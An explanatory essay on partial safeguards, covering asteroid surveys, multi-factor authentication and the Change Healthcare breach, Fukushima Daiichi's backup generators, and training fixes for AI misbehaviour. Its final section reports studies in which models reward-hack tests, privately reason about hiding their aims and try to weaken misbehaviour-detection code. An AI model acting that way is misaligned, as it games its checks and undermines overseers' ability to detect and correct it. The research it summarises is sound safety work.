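The list of large asteroids is also short, and it changes very slowly. A harmless orbit takes thousands of years to shift into Earth's path, so an asteroid that astronomers have checked needs little further attention for a century. Asteroids don't react to being observed, so accounting for most of the large ones did not make the smaller ones more likely to hit Earth.

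An impact that ended civilisation would be an irrecoverable loss, and in the five-cause example such a loss made it risky to stop at 80%. But the yearly chance of disaster in that example was almost 10%, and the asteroid risk is far smaller. The team's figures imply that the first search cut the chance of an impact by an asteroid over 1.4 kilometres wide from about 1 in 14,000 per century to about 1 in 90,000. Risks this small roughly add across centuries, so ten centuries at the lower rate carry a risk of about 1 in 9,000. The team also expected that by 2008 no asteroid wider than about 2.8 kilometres would remain undiscovered.

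## Multi-factor authentication and the accounts left without it

Account security is a harder test for a partial safeguard than asteroids are, because attackers can change their methods when they meet a defence.

Most accounts rely on a password, and anyone who learns it can use it from anywhere. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of a different kind. The password is something the user knows, while the second proof is usually something the user has, such as a phone that receives a code, and sometimes something the user is, such as a fingerprint. The proofs have to differ because a thief who tricks someone out of one password can probably get another the same way. Getting the phone as well is much harder, especially from another country.

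The safeguard is partial in two respects. Attackers sometimes get past it, and many accounts don't have it.

### What Microsoft measured

The best-known estimate of MFA's effect on business accounts comes from Microsoft, which runs the login service for many companies and universities. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated how many accounts on that service attackers took over between April and September 2022. All six authors worked at Microsoft.

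Microsoft can't simply count takeovers, because many victims just change their password and tell nobody. It also has too many accounts to check each one by hand. Meyer and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count drug users. Specialists read the logs of a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and decided which ones attackers had really entered. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate π, the fraction of takeovers that these reviews had caught, and calculated:

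estimated takeovers = takeovers found by reviewers ÷ π

| | With a second factor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers found by reviewers | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Fraction caught (π), 95% interval | 2.20–3.01% | 0.18–0.26% |
| Estimated takeovers | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts taken over | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%.

That figure depends heavily on π. The estimates imply that each group had roughly 700 to 750 million accounts. Reviewers found ten times as many takeovers in the group without MFA, so if they had caught the same fraction in both groups, the reduction would have been about 91%. The increase from 91% to 99% comes from the estimate that reviewers missed far more takeovers among unprotected accounts. Using the ends of the confidence intervals gives a reduction between about 98.9% and 99.4%, but those intervals cover only sampling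 error. Organisations that turned MFA on may also have been more careful in other ways, like the drivers who wore seat belts before any law required it.

A second test in the same study avoids some of these problems. Meyer and colleagues looked at 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, and found 7,861 with MFA that attackers had tried to enter using the right password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, so about 113 got through. There was no comparison group, but one was hardly necessary, since the right password would normally have been enough to enter an account without MFA. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app about 1%.

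The main drawback of multi-factor authentication is inconvenience. Users have to register a device and keep confirming logins on it, which Meyer and colleagues note can reduce adoption and lock more people out of their own accounts.

### Ten thousand accounts

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 accounts, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. Without a second factor, it should expect 200 takeovers. It then protects 99% of the accounts with a measure that is 99.22% effective:

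9,900 × 0.02 × 0.0078 + 100 × 0.02 ≈ 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5

Expected takeovers have fallen by 98%. More than half of those that remain come from the 1% of accounts without protection. If the accounts are independent, the chance of getting through the year with no takeover at all is

(1 − 0.000156)⁹⁹⁰⁰ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.028

so the chance of at least one is still about 97%.

| Accounts protected | Expected takeovers per year | Chance of at least one |
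|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 101 | almost 100% |
| 9,000 | 21 | almost 100% |
| 9,900 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 79% |

Protecting a hundred accounts prevents about two takeovers a year, whether they are the first hundred or the last. But the chance of at least one takeover barely falls until nearly every account is protected. To get it below 10%, the organisation would have to protect every account with a measure about 99.95% effective.

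The expected number of takeovers is the right measure when each takeover is a separate loss. If each account is a private mailbox and breaking into one doesn't help a thief break into others, cutting takeovers from 200 to 3.5 spares 196 people. An email company with a billion users will have some takeovers every day, so the chance of at least one isn't a useful measure for it. That chance matters most when all the accounts are on the same network and an intruder can get from any one of them to everything else. The organisation is then close to a weakest-link system, where the 100 accounts left without multi-factor authentication matter more than the 9,900 that have it.

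### The Change Healthcare breach

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American company UnitedHealth Group, carries insurance claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change portal for remote access to desktop computers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the portal had no multi-factor authentication and that the intruders then moved through other systems and copied data (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). On 21 February they released ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner can't open them. Witty decided to pay a ransom.

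UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, written for the Senate Finance Committee, reports that the intruders gained higher privileges and reached the server that manages accounts across the company. They copied health data between 17 and 20 February. Change had redundant servers in separate data centres, but the company had designed them to cover the loss of a single server or centre, and the ransomware hit many systems at once. Older backups survived, and staff restored services from them onto newly built systems.

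The attack affected 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to a US health department figure reported in Reuters' *Hack at UnitedHealth's tech unit impacted 192.7 million people* (2025). It is still the largest health-care data breach on record. The next largest, at the insurer Anthem in 2015, affected 78.8 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action* (2026).

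Healthcare Dive reported that the attack cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion in 2024, almost twice its first estimate of $1.6 billion. More than $2 billion of that went on the direct response, according to CBS News, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) put the business disruption at nearly $1 billion. These figures exclude the harm to others. Doctors and hospitals couldn't get their claims paid, and by mid-May 2024 UnitedHealth had advanced them about $7 billion. A letter to the company from the Senate HELP Committee (2025) describes significant delays in care. Some physician practices were still dealing with financial and legal effects in June 2026, according to an update to the American Academy of Family Physicians' guide, *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024).

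By most measures, UnitedHealth's security was good. It employed more than 1,300 people in security, spent about $300 million a year on it, and said it stopped over 450,000 attempted intrusions annually. One success in 450,000 attempts is a failure rate of about 0.0002%, but that intrusion cost ten times the yearly security budget. UnitedHealth also required MFA on every application that outsiders could reach, but the portal ran on an old server that came with Change when UnitedHealth bought it in late 2022, and staff were still bringing the server up to the company's standards. Change's own experts had published articles in 2022 urging health-care companies to improve their security, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024).

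A second factor would probably have stopped that login. Microsoft's result for leaked passwords suggests a 98% or 99% chance, but it comes mostly from ordinary attacks, and a gang that hopes for a large ransom has reason to try again by another route.

The breach also shows why barriers inside a network matter. In the example of 10,000 accounts, suppose these barriers stop all but one in a hundred takeovers from leading to control of the whole network. The yearly chance of losing the network is then about 86% without MFA and about 3.5% with MFA on 99% of accounts. So a partial safeguard can greatly reduce the risk of one enormous loss if there is a second layer behind it. But this calculation treats the unprotected accounts as typical, and they often aren't. An account without MFA is likely to be on an old or neglected system, where the other barriers may be weak too. If half the takeovers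 of the 100 accounts without MFA led to control of the network, the yearly chance of losing it would be about 64%.

Organisations find it hard to tell in advance which of these positions they are in. UnitedHealth was asked in a Senate question whether auditors had noticed that Change wasn't using MFA. The company replied that it held security certifications for many applications, including some of Change's, and that outside firms assessed it regularly, but it didn't say whether anyone had noticed. Intruders can also go unseen for some time. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) cites industry data in which 46% of organisations detected attacks only after attackers had taken over accounts, and another 27% later still.

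### How attackers responded

Most attackers have responded to MFA by continuing to try passwords and looking for accounts where a password is enough. Others have learned to get around the second factor, usually by tricking a user into completing the login for them or by taking over a session the user has already opened.

In 2024, 41% of Microsoft's business customers used MFA and some attackers were already getting round it, but more than 99% of attacks on accounts were still password attacks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. Microsoft (2026) reports that attacks on accounts rose by 32% in the first half of 2025 and that over 97% of them were large-scale password attacks. The two percentages may use slightly different definitions, so the fall from 99% to 97% is weak evidence of a shift. They are stronger evidence that attackers still find guessing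 passwords worthwhile. Some accounts are used by programs to log in to other programs, with nobody present to confirm the login on a phone. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* points to gaps in MFA coverage, particularly among these accounts.

In the example, suppose attackers concentrate on the hundred unprotected accounts, raising each one's yearly chance of a takeover from 2% to 20%. The safeguard still prevents 89% of the original 200 takeovers, but the expected number remaining rises from 3.5 to 21.5, about six times the first estimate.

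Few attackers get round MFA, but they account for a large share of the successful attacks on protected accounts. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which MFA and similar login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing (mass messages that trick people into revealing their login details) and 76% of targeted attacks on particular people. If 97% of attacks on protected accounts are automated, then on Google's figures every successful attack comes from the other 3%, and MFA stops between 99.3% and 99.9% of all attacks, depending on how much of that 3% is targeted. If the 3% grew to 30%, ten times as many attacks would succeed, and MFA would stop only 93% to 99%. Its measured effectiveness can therefore fall even if the technology works as well as before, so a figure from 2022 may be out of date.

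So far the shift seems gradual. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* for the first quarter of 2026 describes early signs of new ways to steal login details, but none has yet reached the scale of older ones. One criminal service had moved to new hosting companies after a disruption but had recovered only part of its former capability. Microsoft also counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Most were crude, generic messages. Multi-factor authentication can't stop an employee who has logged in properly from paying a false invoice.

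Defenders have responded with phishing-resistant factors such as passkeys and security keys. A user can be tricked into typing a code from a phone into a fake website. With a passkey, the user's device holds a secret key that it never sends to anyone. The real website sends a fresh random challenge, and the device signs it with that key, which works only for the site's address. A fake site has a different address, so it gets no usable signature even if the user is fooled.

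Passkeys make it almost impossible to steal login details on a large scale, according to Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft*. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) recommends phishing-resistant MFA to individuals and repeats the claim that MFA can block over 99% of attacks on accounts. But a passkey can't protect a session that an intruder takes over after login, or an account that still accepts a password alone. Microsoft also warns that attackers exploit accounts with excessive access, which no login check can fix.

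### Patching and root causes

Passkeys illustrate a long-running argument in software security. Some specialists think blocking known attacks one at a time is nearly useless against an intelligent opponent, and that only removing the underlying flaw works. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a security tester with more than twenty years' experience, argues this with an example from the author's work.

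In *Security Mindset*, the author describes testing one organisation's website every year and finding the same weakness each time. The site displayed text that visitors had typed, and if the text contained program code, other visitors' browsers would run it. Each year the organisation added a filter to catch the latest attack the author had reported, and the next year the author got past it with a different attack. A proper fix converts whatever visitors type into a form that browsers always treat as text, so nobody has to recognise an attack. The author compares the filters to airport security rules that single out shoes and liquids because of past plots.

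If an attacker can write a new version in an afternoon, blocking nine out of ten existing versions delays them by only an afternoon. The 90% is a share of past attacks, so it is a poor guide to the next one, as with the thieves' favourite door in the strongroom example.

The essay still grants that lists of known attacks have some value. Software developers needed many examples of this weakness before they understood what a correct fix looked like, and one more example may reveal it. The essay, written for AI researchers, warns that they may not see many real failures of each kind before they need the fix.

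Removing root causes also has limits. The author spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, and found widely applicable ones for only about 80% of web vulnerabilities. Many of these worked by restricting what programmers could do. For example, certain memory errors disappeared from web applications because programmers could no longer manage memory directly. So fixing root causes is also a partial safeguard, although attackers can't get round it by rewording an old attack.

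The main reply to the argument is that a beatable defence can still prevent most harm, because most attackers want money and stop when an attack no longer pays. Suppose it costs one cent to try a stolen password on an account, and 1% of attempts work. The attack is profitable if the average account is worth more than a dollar to the thief. A second factor that stops 99.22% of the attempts that would otherwise work raises that threshold to about $128. Few private mailboxes are worth that much to a criminal, so a second factor keeps most mailbox owners reasonably safe, even though a determined attacker could beat it.

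Meyer and colleagues' results fit this reply, and so does the gap between automated and targeted attacks in Google's figures. But the reply is much weaker for an account that can lead to a large ransom, because an attacker can spend thousands of dollars on it and still expect a profit. An organisation with 10,000 accounts may have only a few dozen of these. It can accept ordinary MFA on the rest, but it has to identify all the high-value accounts, protect them with phishing-resistant factors and put strong barriers behind them. UnitedHealth's rule already covered the Change portal, but the company hadn't yet applied it to that server.

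## Backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant

Just as ransomware hit Change Healthcare's duplicate servers together, a single tsunami wave on 11 March 2011 cut off the power from all but one of the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast. Three reactors overheated and melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The generators failed together, even without an intruder looking for weak points, because nearly all of them depended on equipment that stood too low.

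### Why a reactor needs power after it shuts down

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop this within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is around 6% of the reactor's full output just after shutdown and around 1% an hour later. For a reactor that produces 2,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 20 megawatts, enough to boil away about 30 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel is eventually exposed and melts. The hot metal around the fuel also reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can explode.

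Most of the systems that remove decay heat need electricity. When a plant stops generating its own, it draws power from the grid, and if the grid fails, emergency diesel generators start. Each of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactor units had two generators, so that the unit would still have backup power if one failed, and Unit 6 had a third. If all of a unit's generators failed, batteries could run its instruments and controls for eight hours. Units 1 to 3 also had emergency cooling systems that could work for some hours without the generators. In Units 2 and 3, for example, steam from the reactor drove a pump that put water back into it.

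### What happened on 11 March

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1 to 3 were running and shut down automatically, while Units 4 to 6 were already out of service for maintenance. The shaking cut every power line to the plant. Generators started in all six units, and the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), by the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), confirms that they supplied the power needed to keep the reactors safe.

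The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and rose 4 to 5 metres above sea level. Barriers designed for a 5.5-metre tsunami kept it out. About ten minutes later, a second wave rose to 14 or 15 metres. The plant's original design had assumed a maximum of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile reached at a nearby port in 1960. The seawater pumps stood about 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings about 10 metres.

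The tsunami wrecked the pumps that supplied seawater to cool ten of the plant's thirteen backup generators. It also flooded electrical equipment on the ground floors and basements of the buildings. The other three generators were air-cooled. Two of these, which served Units 2 and 4, seem to have stayed dry, but the switchgear in the basement beneath them flooded, so their electricity couldn't reach the reactors. The third, which served Unit 6, stood in a separate building on higher ground and kept running. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, count only the twelve generators in service that day, of which eleven failed.

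Within 15 minutes of the flooding, Units 1, 2 and 4 had also lost battery power. Operators in the control room of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the reactors' water levels, and workers took batteries from their own cars to power the instruments. In Unit 1, the operators had been switching the emergency cooling on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. It happened to be off when the power failed, and they couldn't restart it. Acton and Hibbs cite estimates that fuel damage began there three or four hours after the earthquake. Unit 3's batteries lasted about 30 hours, and its fuel began to melt after about 43 hours. Unit 2's fuel began to melt after about 77 hours.

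Years earlier, engineers had linked the units in pairs so that each could draw power from its neighbour. The links could not help Units 1 to 4, because neither unit in either pair had power to supply. But Unit 6 could supply Unit 5, and workers completed that connection about sixteen and a half hours after the blackout began. Both reactors reached a safe, cold state on 20 March. They were easier to cool than Units 1 to 3 because they had shut down before the earthquake.

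Some investigators wondered whether the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, which matters because waterproofing does not protect against shaking. The NAIIC, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, believed that a water leak in the reactor building just after the shaking had not come from the spent fuel pool. Japan's present nuclear regulator, the NRA, later examined when one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems lost voltage. The time roughly matched the flooding of the turbine building, and the NRA concluded that the tsunami was the cause.

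### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several safeguards, in a calculation of reliability. Let Q be the chance that a generator fails when needed. Let β (beta) be the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause, which the model assumes disables every generator at once. Each generator then has a chance βQ of failing with all the others and a chance (1 − β)Q of failing on its own. The chance that two generators both fail is approximately

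F₂ = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose each generator fails once in 1,000 demands. If no failures are shared, β is zero and both generators fail once in a million demands. If 10% are shared, then

F₂ = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

Both now fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Adding a third generator changes only the small second term:

F₃ = 0.0001 + (0.9 × 0.001)³ = 0.0001 + 0.0000000007

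| Generators | Chance that all fail, none shared | Chance that all fail, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,920 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

The third generator cuts the risk by 0.8%, and the fourth by far less. No number of generators can bring the risk below βQ.

A few shared failures are enough to reach this point. With two generators, the shared term is larger whenever β/(1 − β)² is greater than Q. If Q is 1 in 1,000, this happens once β is above about 0.1%. More reliable generators have a lower Q, so shared failures dominate at an even lower β.

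Now suppose that the owner adds a backup of a different kind instead of a third generator. It is a poor one that fails once in 100 demands, ten times as often as a generator, but nothing that disables the generators affects it. The chance of losing everything is then

0.000101 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. A good third generator of the same kind removes 0.8% of the risk that remains, while a bad backup of a different kind removes 99%. Engineers call spare equipment of the same kind redundancy, and equipment that does the same job in a different way diversity.

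The model is crude. A real shared cause may disable only some of the generators, as it did at Fukushima Daiichi. The model also applies the same β every time the grid fails, although generators are more likely to fail together after a large offshore earthquake, which can cause a tsunami as well as cut the power lines.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a plant loses grid power once in ten years, and that a wave high enough to flood its generators comes once in a thousand. If its two generators fail independently, the yearly chance that ordinary faults leave the plant without power is one in ten million. If 10% of one generator's failures also disable the other, the chance is one in 100,000. The yearly chance that a flood leaves the plant without power is one in 1,000, which is 100 times higher. The thousand-year figure has some basis, since Acton and Hibbs report that Japanese researchers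 found layers of sediment in the region from massive tsunamis about a thousand years apart, but it isn't an estimate for the plant itself.

### Where duplication works

The second generator was still worth its cost. Engineers installed it in case the first had an ordinary fault, such as a blocked fuel filter or a starter motor that wouldn't turn, and it protects well against such faults. Even when 10% of failures are shared, it cuts the chance of losing all generators from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. Most losses of grid power do not come with a flood, and on 11 March the generators supplied backup power as designed until the second wave arrived.

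Duplicating backup equipment can help even against a flood if something keeps the water from reaching every copy. The Tokai-2 nuclear plant, about 160 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, had three emergency generators, whose seawater pumps stood in two pits. The same tsunami flooded part of the plant. According to Acton and Hibbs, the plant's owner had built a wall to protect the pits but had so far sealed the gaps around the pipes in only one of them. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled a pump, so the operators had to shut down one generator. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the other two generators kept working. Acton and Hibbs judge that without these improvements the plant would almost certainly have lost all three.

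Tokai-2 is probably the best evidence that small measures could have mattered at Fukushima Daiichi, because two pits at the same plant fared differently on the same day because of some seals around pipes. However, the wave that hit Fukushima Daiichi was a harsher test, and the buildings there would have needed much more than pipe seals.

### Waterproof rooms and higher ground

Acton and Hibbs conclude that the accident was preventable. The measures they list include moving generators and batteries to higher ground or into watertight bunkers, making their connections to the reactors watertight, and protecting the seawater pumps or providing another way to remove heat. Some senior Japanese officials and industry experts privately agreed that such steps would have avoided a severe accident with large releases of radiation. The IAEA likewise notes that TEPCO had not put key safety equipment in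 leak-tight compartments or at higher elevations.

Fukushima Daiichi is usually compared with the Onagawa nuclear plant, about 120 kilometres to the north. Onagawa's owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, moved the planned site to higher ground, farther from the sea, after a civil engineer who knew the local history of tsunamis insisted on it. The tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa, but the plant escaped serious damage. Onagawa is less clear evidence than Tokai-2 because one of its five power lines also survived, so it did not depend on its generators alone. Moving a plant is also practical only before construction.

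For an existing plant, flood protection can be fairly cheap. After a storm surge flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in 1999, French regulators ordered all nineteen of the country's nuclear stations to reassess their flood defences and waterproof the rooms that held emergency equipment. Some also had to raise their dikes. Acton and Hibbs put the cost at €110 million over seven years, or about €6 million per station. They expect the clean-up at Fukushima to cost tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. If a flood would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and €6 million of effective protection would pay for itself in about a month. Even at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, it would take about six years.

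After Fukushima, France planned a much broader programme to protect its 58 reactors against losses of power and cooling. Its estimated cost was €10 billion, or about €170 million per reactor. If the programme prevented the same $100 billion loss, it would pay for itself within two years at the higher flood risk, but only after well over a century at the lower one. This comparison is a little unfair because the programme also covers hazards other than floods, but basic waterproofing is justified over a much wider range of guesses about the danger.

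Emergency power is a weakest-link system, so cheap measures have to protect every part that the power supply needs. Raising the generators alone would not have been enough, because generators that stayed dry at Units 2 and 4 still lost their switchgear. Cooling a reactor also takes more than electricity. Acton and Hibbs point out that with the seawater pumps gone, the plant had no normal way to carry the heat away. The Chinshan plant in Taiwan, whose two reactors have essentially the same design as Fukushima Daiichi's Units 2 and 3, had backups for both power and cooling, with two gas-turbine generators 22 metres above sea level and two reservoirs of emergency cooling water at 62 metres.

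More safeguards of the same kind are therefore worth buying while independent faults cause most of the failures. Once a shared cause is behind most of them, more of the same adds very little, and the money should go to something that cause can't disable, such as another kind of equipment or the same equipment in another place. At Fukushima Daiichi, a fourteenth generator in a basement would almost certainly have flooded with the others, while a watertight room might have kept some of the existing thirteen running.

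### The warnings

TEPCO had several estimates of how high a tsunami could rise at the plant.

| Metres above sea level | |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Tsunami assumed in the original design |
| 4 | Base of the seawater pumps |
| 5.7 | TEPCO's estimate in 2002 |
| 6.1 | TEPCO's estimate in 2009 |
| 10 | Base of the main buildings |
| 14–15 | The wave on 11 March 2011 |
| 15.7 | Highest result of a calculation for TEPCO in 2008 |

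TEPCO's 2002 and 2009 tsunami estimates used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which relied on historical records and assumed that no earthquake off Fukushima would cause a large tsunami. TEPCO maintains that it took the necessary measures in response to these estimates. The IAEA reports that the 2009 measures included raising some pump motors, but that none of them protected the generators from flooding.

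Also in 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a tsunami anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's response to this warning came out in court between 2017 and 2019. According to Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* (2026), the company's civil engineers decided around the end of 2007 to adopt the government's view. In spring 2008, a contractor calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The engineers began to plan an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site.

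On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to keep the existing design height until the study was finished. Makoto Takao, the engineer in charge of tsunami assessment, testified that he "lost heart". A colleague considered the decision a way of "buying time". In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami protection, and TEPCO turned that down too. TEPCO did not report its 2008 results to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the regulator at the time, until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

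Some managers doubted the estimate of a 15.7-metre wave. One told prosecutors that protecting against it had seemed unrealistic. Another thought that academics calling such a wave possible did not give engineers enough reason to design for it. Both may have been thinking of a breakwater and a large seawall, which would have kept the sea off the site. Waterproofing the rooms with the generators, switchgear and batteries would have been a smaller job, and TEPCO could have done it while the experts studied the wave. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no such interim measures and that the regulator did not demand any.

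TEPCO probably had enough time, since almost 32 months passed between Muto's decision and the tsunami. After the accident, another Japanese company planned to build an 18-metre seawall at its plant in about 20 months, although it was under political pressure that TEPCO had not faced in 2008.

Acton and Hibbs also blame the regulator's dependence on the industry and the government, the country's focus on shaking at the expense of flooding, and a belief that a severe accident could not happen. According to Okuyama, the NAIIC's report likewise criticised TEPCO for influencing its regulators and then leaving responsibility to them. Confidence in the grid also played a part. Official guidance required reactors to survive only a "short-term" loss of power, which the industry took to mean 30 minutes or less. An executive told Acton and Hibbs that people had expected the grid to be back within about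 half an hour. That was reasonable for an ordinary fault, but not for an earthquake that damaged power lines across a whole region. The grid's reliability seems to have made people less careful about backup power, much as Peltzman thought seat belts would make drivers less careful.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Acton and Hibbs say only that better practice "might" have predicted the danger. Seismologists had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. The 2008 calculation came close to the tsunami's actual height by assuming a much smaller earthquake nearer the plant.

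The plant's own record could not have settled whether it was safe from a large tsunami. Regular tests show whether a generator starts, so they are a fair guide to Q, but they do not show whether it would keep running in a flood. Unit 1 had been in service for almost forty years when the tsunami came. If such a tsunami comes once in a thousand years, a plant has a 96% chance of going forty years without one, so those years were very weak evidence that the site was safe. The 15.7-metre calculation was uncertain, but it was better evidence.

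## Training fixes that remove most measured misbehaviour in AI models

AI developers can test a model thousands of times before releasing it, whereas nobody could test Fukushima Daiichi's generators against a real tsunami. In these tests, fairly simple changes to training have cut misbehaviour by 75% to 97%. It is harder to know how much of that reduction carries over to ordinary use, because a model may behave differently in a test, and the tests leave out many situations it will meet.

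The models in this section are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Many now work as agents that write and run code, send emails and carry out long tasks with little supervision. After the initial training on text, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score is an imperfect measure of success, so the model may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. For example, if the score depends on a set of tests, the model can write a program that quits before the tests run, so that none fails.

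### How cheating spread to other behaviour

Reward hacking is more serious if it spreads beyond coding exercises. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that it can. Their study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, started with a model that had learned only from text. The researchers taught it some ways to cheat, either through extra training documents describing them or through hints in its instructions. They then chose coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training that they knew were open to cheating, and trained the model on those.

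The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, it privately reasoned in about half of its answers about how to look well behaved while hiding other aims. In 12% of cases when it worked on software from the research project itself, it tried to weaken the code for detecting misbehaviour.

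An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developers did not intend. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow sort of bad behaviour produces a much wider sort. The likely cause is an association the model learned from human-written text, in which characters who cheat also tend to lie and do harm. Training that makes the model more likely to cheat then makes it more likely to do these other things too.

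### Permission to cheat

If that explanation is right, the spread should stop when cheating no longer suggests a bad character. In inoculation prompting, developers try to achieve this by adding a line to the training instructions that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, so that a model that cheats is only following instructions. They leave the line out when people use the model.

In Anthropic's study, a one-line change of this kind cut the final level of misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. If attempts at sabotage fell in the same proportion, they would drop from 12% to between 1.2% and 3%. Adding the line takes almost no effort. Preventing the cheating also worked, but a developer who relies on that has to find the loopholes in thousands of training tasks before the model does.

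Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results outside Anthropic in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating. In five runs without a fix, models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. When the researchers added a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same as models that never had. In an earlier replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tried, so whether the fix works may depend on the model or the set-up.

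Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking when questioned and kept that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A developer who had only asked the model what it thought of cheating would have concluded that the inoculation had worked.

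The wording of the permission also matters. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that a prompt protects better if it reliably brings out the bad behaviour in an untrained model. The paper reports that many prompts fail to do this, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

### Good behaviour that depends on context

MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave the misaligned model standard safety training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers to the sort of questions people ask in chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it had tools and a job to do.

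This is probably because training changes behaviour mainly in situations similar to the training examples. If every example is a chat, a model that answers politely in chat but sabotages code elsewhere gets full marks, so the training does nothing to remove the sabotage. The study supports this explanation, because safety training on a wider variety of situations did work. The chat training covered most conversations but missed the situations where the danger was greatest.

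Inoculation can leave a similar gap. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, found that inoculated behaviour was very rare by default but fairly easy to bring back with a prompt such as "You are evil". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such triggers systematically. They fine-tuned (further trained) models on small sets of insecure code and other bad examples, applied a fix, and asked open-ended questions with and without a cue from the training, such as an instruction to format the answer like code.

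| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixed training almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a cue was present, more than a fifth of answers were misaligned. Large amounts of later harmless training worked much better, though some misalignment remained.

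In another of their experiments, training on harmless-looking facts from Hitler's biography led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. An inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When the researchers put the same prompt back after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also relapsed when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt had far fewer side effects, so Dubiński and colleagues treat these results as examples of what can happen rather than a general pattern.

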